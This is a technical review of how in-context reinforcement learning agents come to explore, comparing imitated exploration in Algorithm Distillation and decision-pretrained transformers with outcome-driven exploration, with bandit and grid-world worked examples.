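# Imitated and outcome-driven exploration in in-context reinforcement learning

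## Exploration and in-context reinforcement learning

In-context reinforcement learning is the ability of a trained neural network to improve at an unfamiliar task by trial and error while its weights stay fixed. What the network learns about the task is held in its input, a running record of its observations, actions and rewards. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces the behaviour to work from 2016 and the name to *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022). Some papers use the name more loosely. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026), for example, also counts learning from demonstrations or retrieved experience. Exploration matters in the stricter sense, where the network improves from its own actions and the rewards they bring.

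An agent explores when it takes an action partly to gain information. Some networks learned to explore by predicting other agents' recorded actions or by predicting correct actions. Others learned to explore because it raised their own rewards during training. The resulting behaviour can look much the same, and distinguishing its origins requires some vocabulary.

### Tasks, rewards and policies

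A task in reinforcement learning consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how each action changes the state, and a rule for the reward, a number the agent receives after each action. At each time step, the agent sees the state, or an observation of part of it, and picks an action. Its policy maps what it sees to probabilities over actions. The return is the sum of the rewards, often with later rewards weighted less. Many tasks are divided into episodes, attempts of limited length after which the agent goes back to a starting state.

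The simplest task that calls for exploration is the multi-armed bandit, named after a gambler facing a row of slot machines. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes an agent that chooses among K actions, or arms, over T rounds. Each arm has its own fixed reward distribution, whose mean the agent does not know. In every round the agent pulls one arm and sees only that arm's reward. In a clinical trial, for example, each treatment could be an arm and each patient a round. A bandit has only one state, so the agent's actions can change what it knows but not the situation it faces.

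Laskin and colleagues used a test called Dark Room, in which the agent starts in the middle of a 9 × 9 grid and knows its own coordinates but cannot see which cell is the goal. In each of the 20 steps of an episode, the agent moves left, right, up or down, or stays put, and it receives a reward of 1 whenever it reaches the goal and 0 otherwise. It can visit at most 21 of the 81 cells in an episode, counting the start, so a single episode is too short to search the whole room. To do well, the agent has to remember from one episode to the next which cells it has ruled out. A harder version has a 17 × 17 grid and gives the reward only once.

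### Why the best-looking action is not enough

A greedy bandit policy estimates each arm's mean from the rewards so far and pulls the arm with the highest estimate. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) describes the general problem that a learner's choices determine which rewards it observes. Because of this, the greedy policy never corrects a wrong estimate of an arm it does not pull.

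*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three arms that give a reward with probability 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The agent starts with an estimate of 0.5 for each. If it happens to pull the worst arm first and gets a reward twice in a row, its estimate for that arm rises while the other two stay at 0.5. The agent then keeps pulling the worst arm, because the estimate for that arm settles near its true value of 0.7, which is still higher than the other two estimates.

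The usual measure of such a failure is regret, the reward lost by not taking the best action from the start. In Slivkins's definition, with μ(a) for the mean reward of arm a and μₘₐₓ for the mean of the best arm,

R(T) = T · μₘₐₓ − Σₜ μ(aₜ)

where aₜ is the arm pulled in round t. The agent stuck on the 0.7 arm loses 0.2 a round, so its regret is 200 after 1,000 rounds and 2,000 after 10,000. This is typical. According to *A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022), greedy choice generally leads to regret that grows in proportion to T, because the best arm can disappoint on its first pull and never get another. Under a good rule regret grows more slowly than T, and the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. Note that only an outside observer can compute regret, since the formula requires the very means that the agent is trying to learn.

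### Three hand-designed rules

Another example from Russo and colleagues helps compare the standard remedies. An agent has pulled arm A 1,000 times with 600 successes, arm B 1,000 times with 400 successes, and arm C five times with two successes. A is clearly better than B. C has the same average as B, but five pulls are too few for a reliable estimate, and C could well be the best of the three. A greedy agent will almost certainly keep pulling A and never learn whether C is better.

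Epsilon-greedy adds random trials. With m(a) for the average reward of arm a so far,

aₜ = the arm with the highest m(a), with probability 1 − ε; any arm, uniformly at random, with probability ε

Random exploration does occasionally pull C, but it pulls B just as often, and those pulls are wasted. Slivkins criticizes the exploration schedule for ignoring the rewards. He shows that if ε shrinks in proportion to t^(−1/3), regret grows roughly as T^(2/3). *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) reports much slower, logarithmic growth when ε shrinks as 1/t, but setting that schedule requires a number smaller than the gap between the best arm and the runner-up, and the agent does not know that gap.

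The upper confidence bound rule (UCB) replaces random trials with a bonus for ignorance. In the version called UCB1, where n(a) is the number of times the agent has pulled arm a,

aₜ = the arm with the highest m(a) + √(2 ln T / n(a))

The square root measures how far the average might still be from the true value. With T = 10,000, the bonus is about 0.14 for A and B but 1.92 for C, which gives totals of 0.74, 0.54 and 2.32, so UCB1 pulls C. If C's average stayed at 0.4, UCB1 would keep pulling C until it had about 160 pulls in total, then go back to A without pulling B at all. Apart from logarithmic factors, regret under UCB1 grows as √T at worst. When T becomes a hundred times larger, regret grows about tenfold at this rate, compared with more than twentyfold at the T^(2/3) rate.

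Thompson sampling, from a 1933 paper on clinical trials, uses chance again but weights it by the evidence. For arms that either pay or do not, the agent keeps two counts per arm, α(a) and β(a), both starting at 1. A success adds one to α and a failure adds one to β. The counts define a beta distribution, a curve over the arm's possible success rates. Each round,

draw θ(a) from Beta(α(a), β(a)) for every arm; aₜ = the arm with the highest θ(a)

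C's distribution, Beta(3, 4), is wide, so its draw sometimes beats A's. Russo and colleagues put the chances of pulling A, B and C at about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. These are also the probabilities that each arm is the best, given the record so far. Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) state in *Can large language models explore in-context?* that Thompson sampling has the same regret rate as UCB.

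Outside bandit problems, the rule is called posterior sampling. The agent draws one task from those still consistent with the evidence, in proportion to its probability, and acts optimally for that task. In Dark Room, the agent would pick a cell it had not ruled out, walk there as if it were the goal, and pick another if it got no reward.

### Learning inside the context

A transformer is a neural network that reads a sequence, called its context, and outputs probabilities for what comes next. In a language model the context is text, while in the systems discussed here it holds observations, actions and rewards. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a network runs on a new bandit. The context starts empty. The network outputs probabilities over the arms, the program samples one arm, and the bandit returns a reward. The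 program then appends the arm and the reward to the context and runs the network again. If the network picks better arms in round 500 than in round 1, only the context can account for the difference.

Laskin and colleagues call this in-context learning and contrast it with ordinary in-weights learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the network's weights after each batch of experience. They also distinguish it from a language model picking up a pattern from examples in its prompt, where somebody else has chosen the examples. A network that learns by trial and error has to produce its own evidence, so what it learns depends on what it tries.

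The weights must come from somewhere, and a common source is behaviour cloning, which means training a network to predict the actions in a set of records. The loss that training minimises is the negative log-likelihood,

L(w) = − Σ log P(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, oₜ ; w)

where w stands for the weights, aₜ for the recorded action, hₜ₋₁ for the history before it and oₜ for the current observation. An action to which the network gave a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. The loss is lowest when the probabilities match the frequencies in the records. So if the records come from Thompson sampling, and arm C follows histories like the one above 18 per cent of the time, a network that predicts perfectly gives C a probability of 0.18. Sample from its predictions and it explores as Thompson sampling does. Reward appears in the formula only as part of the history. Nothing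 in it favours a prediction because the predicted action paid off.

### One act, three origins

If a trained network pulls arm C after seeing the record above, it may do so because its training data contained exploratory pulls. For example, Algorithm Distillation trains a network to predict the next action in a source algorithm's learning histories, which are the full records it produced while learning one task after another.

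Exploration may instead come from uncertainty about the right answer. In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained what they call a decision-pretrained transformer to predict a task's optimal action from a record of interactions with it. When the record doesn't determine which action is optimal, the network assigns probability to several, and sampling from that distribution tries them out. Lee and colleagues stress that it explores "despite not being explicitly trained to explore".

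An agent may also pull an uncertain arm because doing so increased its reward during training. RL², a method from 2016, uses reinforcement learning to train an agent with memory on its total reward over several episodes of an unknown task. In a bandit task, pulling an uncertain arm early sometimes leads to better pulls later, and training then makes such early pulls more likely.

The useful distinction is between the last case and the other two. Exploration is imitated if the network learned it by predicting recorded or labelled actions, without being rewarded in training for its own exploratory acts. It is outcome-driven if the network learned it because exploring raised its own returns.

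Researchers disagree about how much the difference matters. Krishnamurthy and colleagues discount earlier demonstrations of in-context reinforcement learning because the networks were "explicitly trained to produce this behavior". Moeini and colleagues concede that this may hold for training on recorded or labelled actions, but not for training on rewards, where they say the network itself discovers that a learning algorithm is a good solution. *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (2026) draws the same contrast. The objection fits Algorithm Distillation well, but it fits decision pretraining less well because the labels there are always the best action, never an exploratory one. The word "discovers" needs some care for RL², because its designers chose tasks with hidden answers and a return that spans several episodes, a setting in which exploring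 increases the return.

### What "without reward" can mean

Imitated exploration is learned without reward in one sense, but not in at least two others.

| Training method | Rewards in the context | Rewards behind the training data | Rewards in the network's own training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm Distillation | Yes | Yes, the source algorithm learned from them | No |
| Decision pretraining | Yes | Yes, they settle which action is the correct label | No |
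| RL² | Yes | No separate data, the agent gathers its own | Yes |

Lee and colleagues note that when the optimal action for a training task is unknown, one can find it by running a reinforcement learning algorithm with good regret guarantees on that task. The transformer's labels then come from an algorithm that learned from rewards, even though the transformer itself never receives a reward for acting.

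*Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) goes further by replacing the rewards in the context with preference feedback, so the network sees no reward in training or in use. Its supervised variant still trains on target actions, which provide information about which action is right. *From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (2026) falls between imitation and reinforcement of the network's own exploration. It trains a transformer to estimate the value of actions from recorded rewards, so reward enters the loss, but other agents earned that reward.

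### Robustness and drives

How well exploration holds up may depend on whether an agent learned it by imitation or from rewards. *From Weak Data to Strong Policy* argues that a network trained to predict behaviour depends heavily on the quality of the recorded actions. But Moeini and colleagues say the early agents trained on rewards did well only on tasks similar to their training tasks.

The other question is what exploration shows about drives. A drive here is a disposition to pursue something, such as information, across many tasks, even when doing so has no benefit. In the last round of a bandit, nothing learned can be used later, so the arm with the highest expected reward also gives the highest expected return. UCB1 may still pull C, because its bonus doesn't depend on how many rounds remain, and Thompson sampling may too. A network that copied either rule faithfully would do the same.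 Training on total reward would push an agent to stop exploring in the last round, if it could tell that the round was the last. So exploration that has no benefit could be a sign of a drive, or the network could have copied a formula from its data. Can we tell which from how the network came to explore?

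## How Algorithm Distillation copies exploration

Algorithm Distillation (AD) is the clearest case of imitated exploration, because its transformer never acts in any task until training is over. Laskin and colleagues at DeepMind defined an algorithm broadly as any rule that turns a long record of observations, actions and rewards into probabilities for the next action. UCB fits that definition, and so does a neural network whose weights change as it trains. They reasoned that another network could learn such a rule by learning to predict the actions in records the rule had produced.

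### From learning histories to a new task

Algorithm Distillation starts by collecting training data. A program draws a task at random and trains the source algorithm on it from scratch until it more or less solves the task. The program saves the whole learning history, including the aimless early episodes. In Dark Room, a history might begin with the agent wandering around the grid and end, many episodes later, with the agent walking straight to the goal. The program repeats this with other tasks, restarting the source algorithm from scratch each time, until it has N histories.

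Next comes the transformer. Whole histories are too long for it, since its computing cost grows with the square of the length of its context. So the program cuts random slices out of the histories, each long enough to span several episodes, and trains the transformer to predict every action in a slice from what came before it. The loss is the one for behaviour cloning, summed over the histories:

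L(w) = − Σₙ Σₜ log P(aₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ | hₜ₋₁⁽ⁿ⁾, oₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ ; w)

where n numbers the histories and t the steps within each one. What sets AD apart is the data. The history h reaches back into earlier episodes, and the agent whose actions the transformer predicts was still learning.

After training, the network acts in a new task with its weights frozen. Its context starts empty and fills as it acts. Once the context is full, the oldest steps drop out.

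### Why predicting a learner means predicting improvement

Suppose a slice covers three Dark Room episodes. In the first, the agent wanders and gets no reward. In the second, it happens to reach the goal, and in the third, it goes there more directly. A network that predicted random wandering in the third episode would give each of the five actions a probability of 0.2, which adds 1.61 to the loss at every step. A network that used the earlier reward to give the move towards the goal a probability of 0.8 would add only 0.22 whenever the agent made that move. Training lowers the loss, so it favours weights that link a reward in one episode to better actions in the next.

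Laskin and colleagues call the result a policy improvement operator, which maps a record of behaviour to somewhat better behaviour. In a new task, the transformer's context fills with its own attempts. It predicts what a learner with that history would do next, which is usually a little better than the earlier attempts. That action is then added to the context.

This argument requires histories that contain improvement. To test it, Laskin and colleagues trained a second transformer with the same design and multi-episode contexts, but only on recordings of fully trained experts, a method they call Expert Distillation. Its returns stayed flat or got worse from one episode to the next in both versions of Dark Room and in a 3D maze. Every expert recording shows an agent that has already learned where the goal is, so the data doesn't show how to act in a new task, where the goal is unknown. Expert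 Distillation improved slightly in a fourth environment, where the agent restarts at a random spot, because it sometimes landed next to its target.

"In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation" also reports tests in which the context was filled in advance with parts of a source algorithm's history, some nearly random and some nearly expert. The expert-trained transformer stayed at about the level of the history in its context. AD improved from every starting point until it was close to optimal, and got there faster when the starting point was better.

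Algorithm Distillation also needs a context long enough to show the improvement. Signs of learning first appeared when the context was about as long as one episode, and near-optimal learning required a context of two to four episodes. A much shorter context leaves out the previous attempt, so the model can't improve on it.

### What the copies learned to do

One test compared AD directly with UCB, its source algorithm, on a bandit with ten arms and 100 pulls. In 95 per cent of training cases, the odd-numbered arms were more likely to give a reward. At test time, the researchers reversed this to favour the even-numbered arms. AD still did nearly as well as UCB, so its exploration didn't depend on memorising which arms were good in training.

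In the larger experiments, the source algorithms used neural networks. For the Dark environments, Laskin and colleagues collected 2,000 learning histories from A3C, a method in which many copies of an agent act in parallel and make rewarded actions more likely. In Dark Key-to-Door, the agent must find an invisible key and then an invisible door on a 9 × 9 grid. It gets a reward of 1 for each and has 50 steps per episode. The key and door can each be in any of the 81 cells, which gives 6,561 tasks, and the transformer saw fewer than 2,000 of them in training. For Watermaze, the 3D maze, they collected 4,000 histories from DQN, a method that estimates the future reward of each action. The agent sees the maze as a small colour image and must find a hidden platform, which can be anywhere in a continuous space.

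AD learned in context in all of these environments. The results are averages over five trained networks with 20 test runs each. Each run lasted 1,000 episodes in the Dark environments and 160 in Watermaze. In Key-to-Door, AD's returns were close to optimal on mostly unseen tasks. In the Dark environments, AD also matched the final returns of RL², which learns from rewards.

In-context learning depended heavily on the number of training tasks. Networks trained on 1, 9 or 18 Key-to-Door tasks did not learn in context on new ones. Those trained on 37 to 151 tasks improved somewhat over 300 episodes, and the best networks were trained on 1,212 or 2,424. A few examples of exploration were evidently not enough for a network to learn a way of exploring that worked on new tasks, even on the same small grid.

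### How a copy can learn faster than its source

AD needed fewer steps than its source algorithms to reach good returns, even though it was trained to imitate them, because of how the training data was recorded. A3C ran 100 actors at once and pooled their experience, but each actor's record went into a separate file. The actor in any one file improves after little experience of its own because it also benefits from the experience of the other 99. A transformer trained on these single-actor records therefore learns to imitate a learner about a hundred times more data-efficient than the real one.

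A similar gain is possible with a single actor. Laskin and colleagues ran A3C with one actor for 2,000 episodes on each of 2,048 Key-to-Door tasks and kept only every tenth episode. The shortened histories show the same progress in 200 episodes, and a transformer trained on them learned much faster than A3C. The source algorithms in the main experiments eventually reached slightly higher returns, but they needed separate weights for each task.

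Editing the histories this way also changes what exploration the transformer has to predict. Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, derive what a perfectly trained AD network would output:

P(a | x) = Σ_M P(M | x) · P(a | x, M)

Here x is the context, M is a possible task, and the sum runs over all tasks. The first factor is the probability of M given x, and the second is the probability that the source algorithm would take action a in M after x. Ma and colleagues call this posterior sampling, although the network takes the actions the source algorithm would take in the inferred task, and those may be far from optimal.

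If the context contains everything the source algorithm knew, the task M does not affect the second factor. UCB, for example, picks the same arm for a given record of pulls and rewards whatever the true means are, so the formula describes plain copying. M can matter when the context leaves out something the source algorithm knew. Suppose a Dark Room agent finds the goal in one of the nine deleted episodes and walks straight there in the next episode that survives. The transformer cannot see how the agent learned the location, so its best prediction is spread over routes to all the cells that could still hold the goal. Sampling from that prediction makes it search those cells. Some of AD's exploration may therefore come from gaps in the data rather than from copying exploratory actions. This is an inference from the formula, not a measured result, but it would make AD more similar to decision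 pretraining than the standard description suggests.

Choosing how much of a history to delete takes trial and error. In *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba*, Beaussant and Mounsif (2025) kept every fourth, eighth or tenth episode, depending on the environment. They warn that deleting too many episodes makes learning unstable, while keeping too many takes more computing time and can make the copy learn more slowly.

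A transformer trained on complete learning histories also copies the source algorithm's slowness. Son, Lee and Kim (2025) point out in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning* that most source algorithms change their policy in small steps, some of them deliberately, so the agent keeps repeating poor actions for a while after it has found something better. They have the transformer also predict observations and rewards, and use those predictions to compare possible courses of action before taking one. On simulated robot-arm tasks, this raised AD's success rate from 73 to 83 per cent for inserting a peg and from 67 to 71 per cent for sweeping, but lowered it from 86 to 84 per cent for reaching. With planning added, the agent chooses actions for their predicted reward, so its behaviour is no longer pure imitation.

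Another option is to choose which histories to keep. In *Filtering Learning Histories Enhances In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) scored each history by its average return, the gap between its best and worst episodes, and how little its returns fell between episodes. High-scoring histories were more likely to stay in the training set. Filtering raised AD's average return by 25 per cent in Dark Room and by 2 to 5 per cent in three variants. When 30 per cent of the histories came from agents that acted at random and never learned, the gain in Dark Room was 91 per cent. These results support Run and Ding's view that the distribution of histories is "the critical design variable" for AD.

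### Exploration from a noisy expert

In *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation*, Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) generated learning histories without running a learning algorithm. In the grid environments, they used a program that knows where the goal is and walks there. At each step, the program makes a random move with probability ε and the correct move otherwise. The value of ε starts at 1 and shrinks a little after every action until it reaches 0, where it stays for the last tenth of the data. The behaviour therefore goes from aimless to expert, as it would in a real learning history.

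AD-epsilon trains transformers on histories of expert behaviour with added noise that is gradually reduced. These transformers learned to find goals they had not seen in training. In Dark Room, there were 65 training goals and 16 test goals. Expert Distillation also relied on expert behaviour but mostly failed. The main difference is the noise that AD-epsilon adds.

It is strange that this works, because the expert already has the goal's location and gains no information from its random moves. But the transformer has to predict the expert's moves from a context that may not reveal the goal, so the formula from Ma and colleagues applies in full. Until a reward appears, good predictions have to combine random moves with moves towards every place where the goal could still be. The search can arise from this uncertainty about the expert's destination.

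Zisman and colleagues also kept the noise from falling to zero, so that even the best behaviour in the data was poor. In Dark Room that behaviour earned an average of 6.36 per episode, while the transformer reached 14.08. In Key-to-Door the figures were 1.0 and 1.74, out of a possible 2. Exact prediction followed by sampling can't account for this, since it would reproduce the remaining noise. Always taking the most likely action would remove much of that noise, because the correct action is still more likely than any single random one.

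Very poor data limits what the transformer can learn. When the best policy in Key-to-Door reached only 15 per cent of the maximum return, the transformer learned to fetch the key but not to find the door, which rarely appeared in the histories. The speed of the simulated learning also mattered. Zisman and colleagues spread the decline in noise over 200 to 10,000 episodes per task and got the best results at 2,000. They suggest that a fast decline leaves too little exploration in the data, while a slow one makes the improvement hard to detect, especially if the context is too short to capture it.

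So AD can work without a learner, but it still needs a competent policy. For Watermaze, Zisman and colleagues trained agents with reinforcement learning, then added noise to the resulting policies.

### Longer contexts and continuous actions

The 2022 experiments used short episodes and a few possible actions. Beaussant and Mounsif applied AD to four simulated robot tasks, such as running at an unknown target speed, with episodes of 50 to 200 steps. They replaced the transformer with Mamba, a network that keeps a running summary of the sequence and whose computation grows in proportion to the sequence's length. Mamba did better than a transformer of similar size on all four tasks, though only slightly on two.

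Their results show that two to four episodes of context are not always enough. In the running task, only a network whose context held the whole shortened history learned effectively. The longest contexts also did best for a four-legged robot that had to discover which way to run, but a shorter context gave faster learning for a simple two-jointed arm.

Robot actions are continuous quantities, so Beaussant and Mounsif trained the network to minimise the squared difference between the recorded action and its prediction. The prediction that minimises this error is the average action the source algorithm takes after a given history. If the source pushed a joint left or right at random, the average would be no push, and the network would not copy the random exploration. It can copy only exploration that follows a pattern, such as trying a new direction after an old one has failed. Beaussant and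 Mounsif report that in a pushing task the network with the full context seemed to explore more extensively than the others, which suggests that the histories contained such patterns.

A copy can also start exploring again when early pulls drop out of its context. Ma and colleagues trained AD on UCB histories from 1,000 bandits. Each history had 50 pulls, then an interruption of 50 irrelevant steps with random actions and no reward, then 50 more pulls on the same bandit. Without an interruption at test time, the copies tracked UCB well. With one, a copy with a short context no longer had access to its early pulls and started exploring the arms again. UCB would not restart its exploration, because it keeps its counts. A copy with a longer context handled a 50-step interruption but did much worse with interruptions of 100 and 200 steps. A network that compresses older experience into a compact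 memory matched UCB at both of these longer delays.

The copy explored again because its memory was short. With few or no pulls to go on, it did what UCB does in that situation. This renewed exploration reduced reward, and an observer who saw only the actions might mistake it for a preference for information.

### Where the copied exploration came from

The exploration in AD's training data has a different origin in each case.

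| Source of the histories | What made the recorded agent explore |
|---|---|
| UCB | A bonus for arms with few pulls |
| A3C | Random draws from the policy, plus a training bonus (weight 0.01) for keeping the probabilities spread out |
| DQN | A random action now and then, with ε set to 0.01 |
| Noisy expert | A random action with a probability that falls over time |

People designed UCB's bonus to encourage exploration. The exploration in A3C and DQN is cruder and comes from randomness that the designers built into training. Rewards do shape the recorded histories, since A3C makes an action more probable after it has led to reward. Filtering selects further by keeping the histories with better returns. In all of these cases, though, the rewards went to the recorded agent and not to the transformer that imitates it.

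Some of the randomness may come from label smoothing rather than from the histories. Label smoothing trains the network to leave some probability on actions that the source did not take, and Laskin and colleagues got better results with it in the harder version of Dark Room. At their setting, with five actions, the recorded action has a target of 0.84 and each of the others 0.04. A network that fits these targets gives every action a probability of at least 4 per cent, even one that the source would almost never take. A few extra random moves could well help in a large room with a single reward per episode.

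The copy's own returns can matter in one way, when researchers use them to choose among trained networks. Laskin and colleagues built a version of AD with an older type of network, tried several sizes, and chose among them by the reward that the trained networks earned. Tuning a system this way selects for exploration that earns reward, though only among a few candidates.

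## How decision pretraining produces exploration

The decision-pretrained transformer (DPT) learns to predict the best action in a task, rather than the next step of a learning history. Unlike Algorithm Distillation, it therefore doesn't need recordings of an agent that gets better, and the record it reads can consist entirely of random actions. Researchers often describe both methods as imitation. For example, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025) write in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* that existing methods train transformers to imitate the actions in their datasets, but this description is misleading for DPT.

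### What the transformer predicts

Each training example consists of a context D, a query state s and a label a*. A program draws a task at random and collects D, a set of interactions with that task. It picks s independently of D and takes a* from an optimal policy for the task. In Lee and colleagues' version of Dark Room, a 10 × 10 grid, D holds 100 random steps and s is a random cell. The label is the next move on a direct route from that cell to the goal. The program can compute the label because it has the goal's location, but the transformer receives only D and s as input.

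Training minimises

L(w) = − Σᵢ Σⱼ log P(a*ᵢ | sᵢ, Dᵢ,ⱼ ; w)

where i numbers the examples and Dᵢ,ⱼ is the first j interactions in context i. The transformer has to predict the same label again and again as the evidence grows, so it gets practice at every stage between ignorance and near certainty. Unlike the actions that AD predicts, a* may appear nowhere in the record.

Lee and colleagues use the trained network in two ways. Offline, it receives a ready-made context from a new task and takes the most probable action. Online, it samples each action from its probabilities and builds its own context, which grows after every episode.

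A DPT's exploration depends on the rule for choosing actions as well as on the model's weights. In the earlier bandit example, arm A had a chance of about 0.82 of being the best arm, and the barely tested arm C had about 0.18. A perfectly trained DPT would output the same probabilities if its training tasks matched the assumptions behind them. Taking the most likely action means pulling A every time, which is sensible if no later decision depends on the result. Sampling from the probabilities means pulling C in about 18 per cent of rounds at first, which eventually shows whether C is better.

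### Three doors and one prize

A simple game shows where the exploration comes from. A prize is behind one of three doors, each equally likely, and stays there. The player opens one door per round until they find it. An expert who knows where the prize is opens the right door in the first round.

Over many games, the expert opens each door a third of the time. A network that copies the expert from the current state alone gives each door a probability of one third. The state looks the same in every round, so the network goes on doing this however often it fails. Let E be the expected number of failures before the first success. With probability 2/3 the first try fails, which adds one failure and puts the network back where it started:

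E = 2/3 · (1 + E), so E = 2

DPT trains on the same expert's answers but pairs each answer with a context. Suppose the contexts come from a player who opens doors at random. When the context shows only that door 1 is empty, the label is door 2 in half the examples and door 3 in the other half. The best prediction therefore gives door 1 a probability of 0 and doors 2 and 3 a probability of 1/2 each. Its loss on each of these examples is 0.69, compared with 1.10 for a prediction that gives every door 1/3.

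Sampling from these predictions never reopens an empty door. The first try succeeds with probability 1/3, the second try is the successful one with probability 2/3 · 1/2 = 1/3, and the third with the remaining 1/3. The expected number of failures is

E = 1/3 · 0 + 1/3 · 1 + 1/3 · 2 = 1

With K doors, the copying network averages K − 1 failures, and the network that uses the context averages (K − 1)/2.

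DPT searches in this way even though every label names the door with the prize.

Optimal-action labels do not produce every useful kind of exploration. In a task where one of ten doors is correct and a notice identifies it, reading the notice takes a round and earns no reward, but it replaces a search that would fail 4.5 times on average. An expert who already knows the correct door never reads the notice, so reading is never the label, and a perfectly trained DPT gives it a probability of zero. DPT tries an action only if that action might be the best one, so it does not take actions that only provide information. Posterior sampling has the same limitation.

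### Equivalence with posterior sampling

Lee and colleagues prove that an ideally trained DPT takes actions with exactly the same probabilities as posterior sampling. In a bandit, the best possible prediction of the label is

P(a | D) = Σ_M P(M | D) · [a is the best arm in M]

where M is a possible task and the bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. Posterior sampling draws M with probability P(M | D), so it pulls arm a with this same probability. The formula resembles the one that Ma and colleagues derived for AD, but the optimal action for M has replaced the source algorithm's action.

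One of the proof's three assumptions is exact fit, meaning that the network's probabilities equal the true ones for every possible input. Lee and colleagues support this by noting that the average error shrinks towards zero as the number of training examples grows. But this average is over training contexts, and an agent working online builds its own contexts, some of which may be rare in training.

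Another assumption is coverage, which requires the training data to give some probability to every context and query state that can come up. The last is compliance, which requires each action in the context to depend only on what the recorded agent had observed so far, not on hidden knowledge of the task. Random choices are compliant, as are those of Thompson sampling or of PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, but the choices of an expert who knows the answer are not.

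Tasks with several steps need one more change, because posterior sampling keeps the same sampled task for a whole episode, while standard DPT samples afresh at every step. In Dark Room, it could therefore move towards one possible goal and then turn towards another. For the theorem, Lee and colleagues also give the network the states and actions from the current episode so far. They describe the standard version as "a convenient approximation".

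The equivalence guarantees that, in tasks with finitely many states and actions, regret grows no faster than roughly the square root of the number of episodes. The bound also contains a factor for how much more common any task is in use than in training. If a task in use never occurred in training, that factor is infinite and there is no guarantee. In practice, Chen and colleagues found that DPT and two variants failed tests that an exact posterior sampler should pass, in some cases despite regret close to that of Thompson sampling.

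### Why the source of the context drops out

By Bayes' rule, the probability of a bandit task M given a context is

P(M | D) ∝ P(M) · Πⱼ P(rⱼ | aⱼ, M) · P(aⱼ | Dⱼ₋₁, M)

where rⱼ is the reward in round j and the last factor is the probability that the recorded agent chose arm aⱼ. If the agent was compliant, that factor is the same for every M and cancels. What remains is how common the task was in training and how well it explains the rewards.

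Lee and colleagues show that all compliant sources of context therefore lead to the same ideal model, provided the same contexts are possible under each. The contexts could come from Thompson sampling or PPO, for example. If the source algorithm pulls arms at random, AD's transformer learns to pull arms at random, while a DPT trained on the same records with optimal labels learns posterior sampling. DPT's exploration is imitated in the sense that the network learned it by predicting labels, but it does not copy the exploration recorded in the contexts.

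*OMGPT* (2025), which applies pretrained transformers to operational decisions, reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. Changing the source of the context changes which inputs the network sees, but not the right answer for a given input. The argument also covers on-policy context, which the transformer itself produces during training. It assumes unlimited data and a network flexible enough to represent the right answer.

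With limited data, the source of the contexts still matters. In one Dark Room experiment, Lee and colleagues took the labels from agents trained with PPO and varied only the contexts. Random contexts gave slightly worse results in some settings than contexts from the PPO agents' own training. In *Transformers as Decision Makers*, Lin, Bai and Mei (2024) derive an error bound that grows with the mismatch between the expert that supplies the labels and the algorithm that collected the contexts. In AD, the same algorithm does both, so there is no such mismatch.

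### When the recorded agent knew the answer

Breaking compliance can ruin exploration. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with an example of two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. In the records, an expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on these records correctly learns that the prize is in whichever box the expert opens.

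When the model chooses for itself, it has no information, so it picks a box at random. If it then interprets its choice as the expert's, it predicts a prize with certainty, although the true probability is still one half. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. They solve it by treating the model's own action as an intervention, which provides evidence only through its results.

They also give an example with a five-armed bandit, where the effect is easy to calculate. The best arm pays with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. A noisy expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose the model pulls arm 3 first and gets nothing. If the update includes the expert's probabilities, the scores are

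arm 3: 0.6 · 0.25 = 0.15; each other arm: 0.1 · 0.75 = 0.075

The scores add up to 0.45, so the probability that arm 3 is the best rises from 0.20 to 0.33 after a failure. Without the expert's probabilities, the scores are 0.25 for arm 3 and 0.75 for each of the others, and the probability falls to 0.08, as it should.

Ortega and colleagues ran each version three times for 20 rounds, with arm 1 as the best arm. In one run of the faulty version, the agent pulled arm 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds and got five rewards. In another it settled mostly on arm 2, and in the third it found arm 1. The agent found arm 1 in all three runs of the corrected version, which is essentially Thompson sampling. Six short runs are too few to measure the difference, but the results are consistent with the calculation.

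The same error could make the copying network in the three-door game perform worse if it had a memory. In the expert's records, an agent that opens door 1 always finds the prize there. No record shows what to do after opening an empty door, and the most similar examples all favor opening door 1 again, so the network might never try another door.

DPT avoids the problem by separating the two roles. The expert who knows the task supplies only the label, and an agent without that knowledge supplies the actions in the context. Two years earlier, Ortega and colleagues had proposed a similar scheme in which the model acts during training, an expert reveals what it would have done at each step, and the loss depends on the expert's action. This amounts to decision pretraining with on-policy context. It requires an expert who can respond to any situation the model gets into, and Ortega and colleagues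 regarded learning from recorded demonstrations alone as an open problem.

Lee and colleagues trained a second DPT on contexts with extra pulls of the best arm, which breaks compliance. It behaved much like the lower confidence bound rule (LCB), which subtracts UCB's uncertainty bonus instead of adding it and so favours arms with many pulls. This DPT did better than the standard one on ready-made datasets that contained expert choices, because a large number of pulls in those datasets was a sign of a good arm. Online, the same tendency would be an error, because the network would favour an arm just for having already pulled it.

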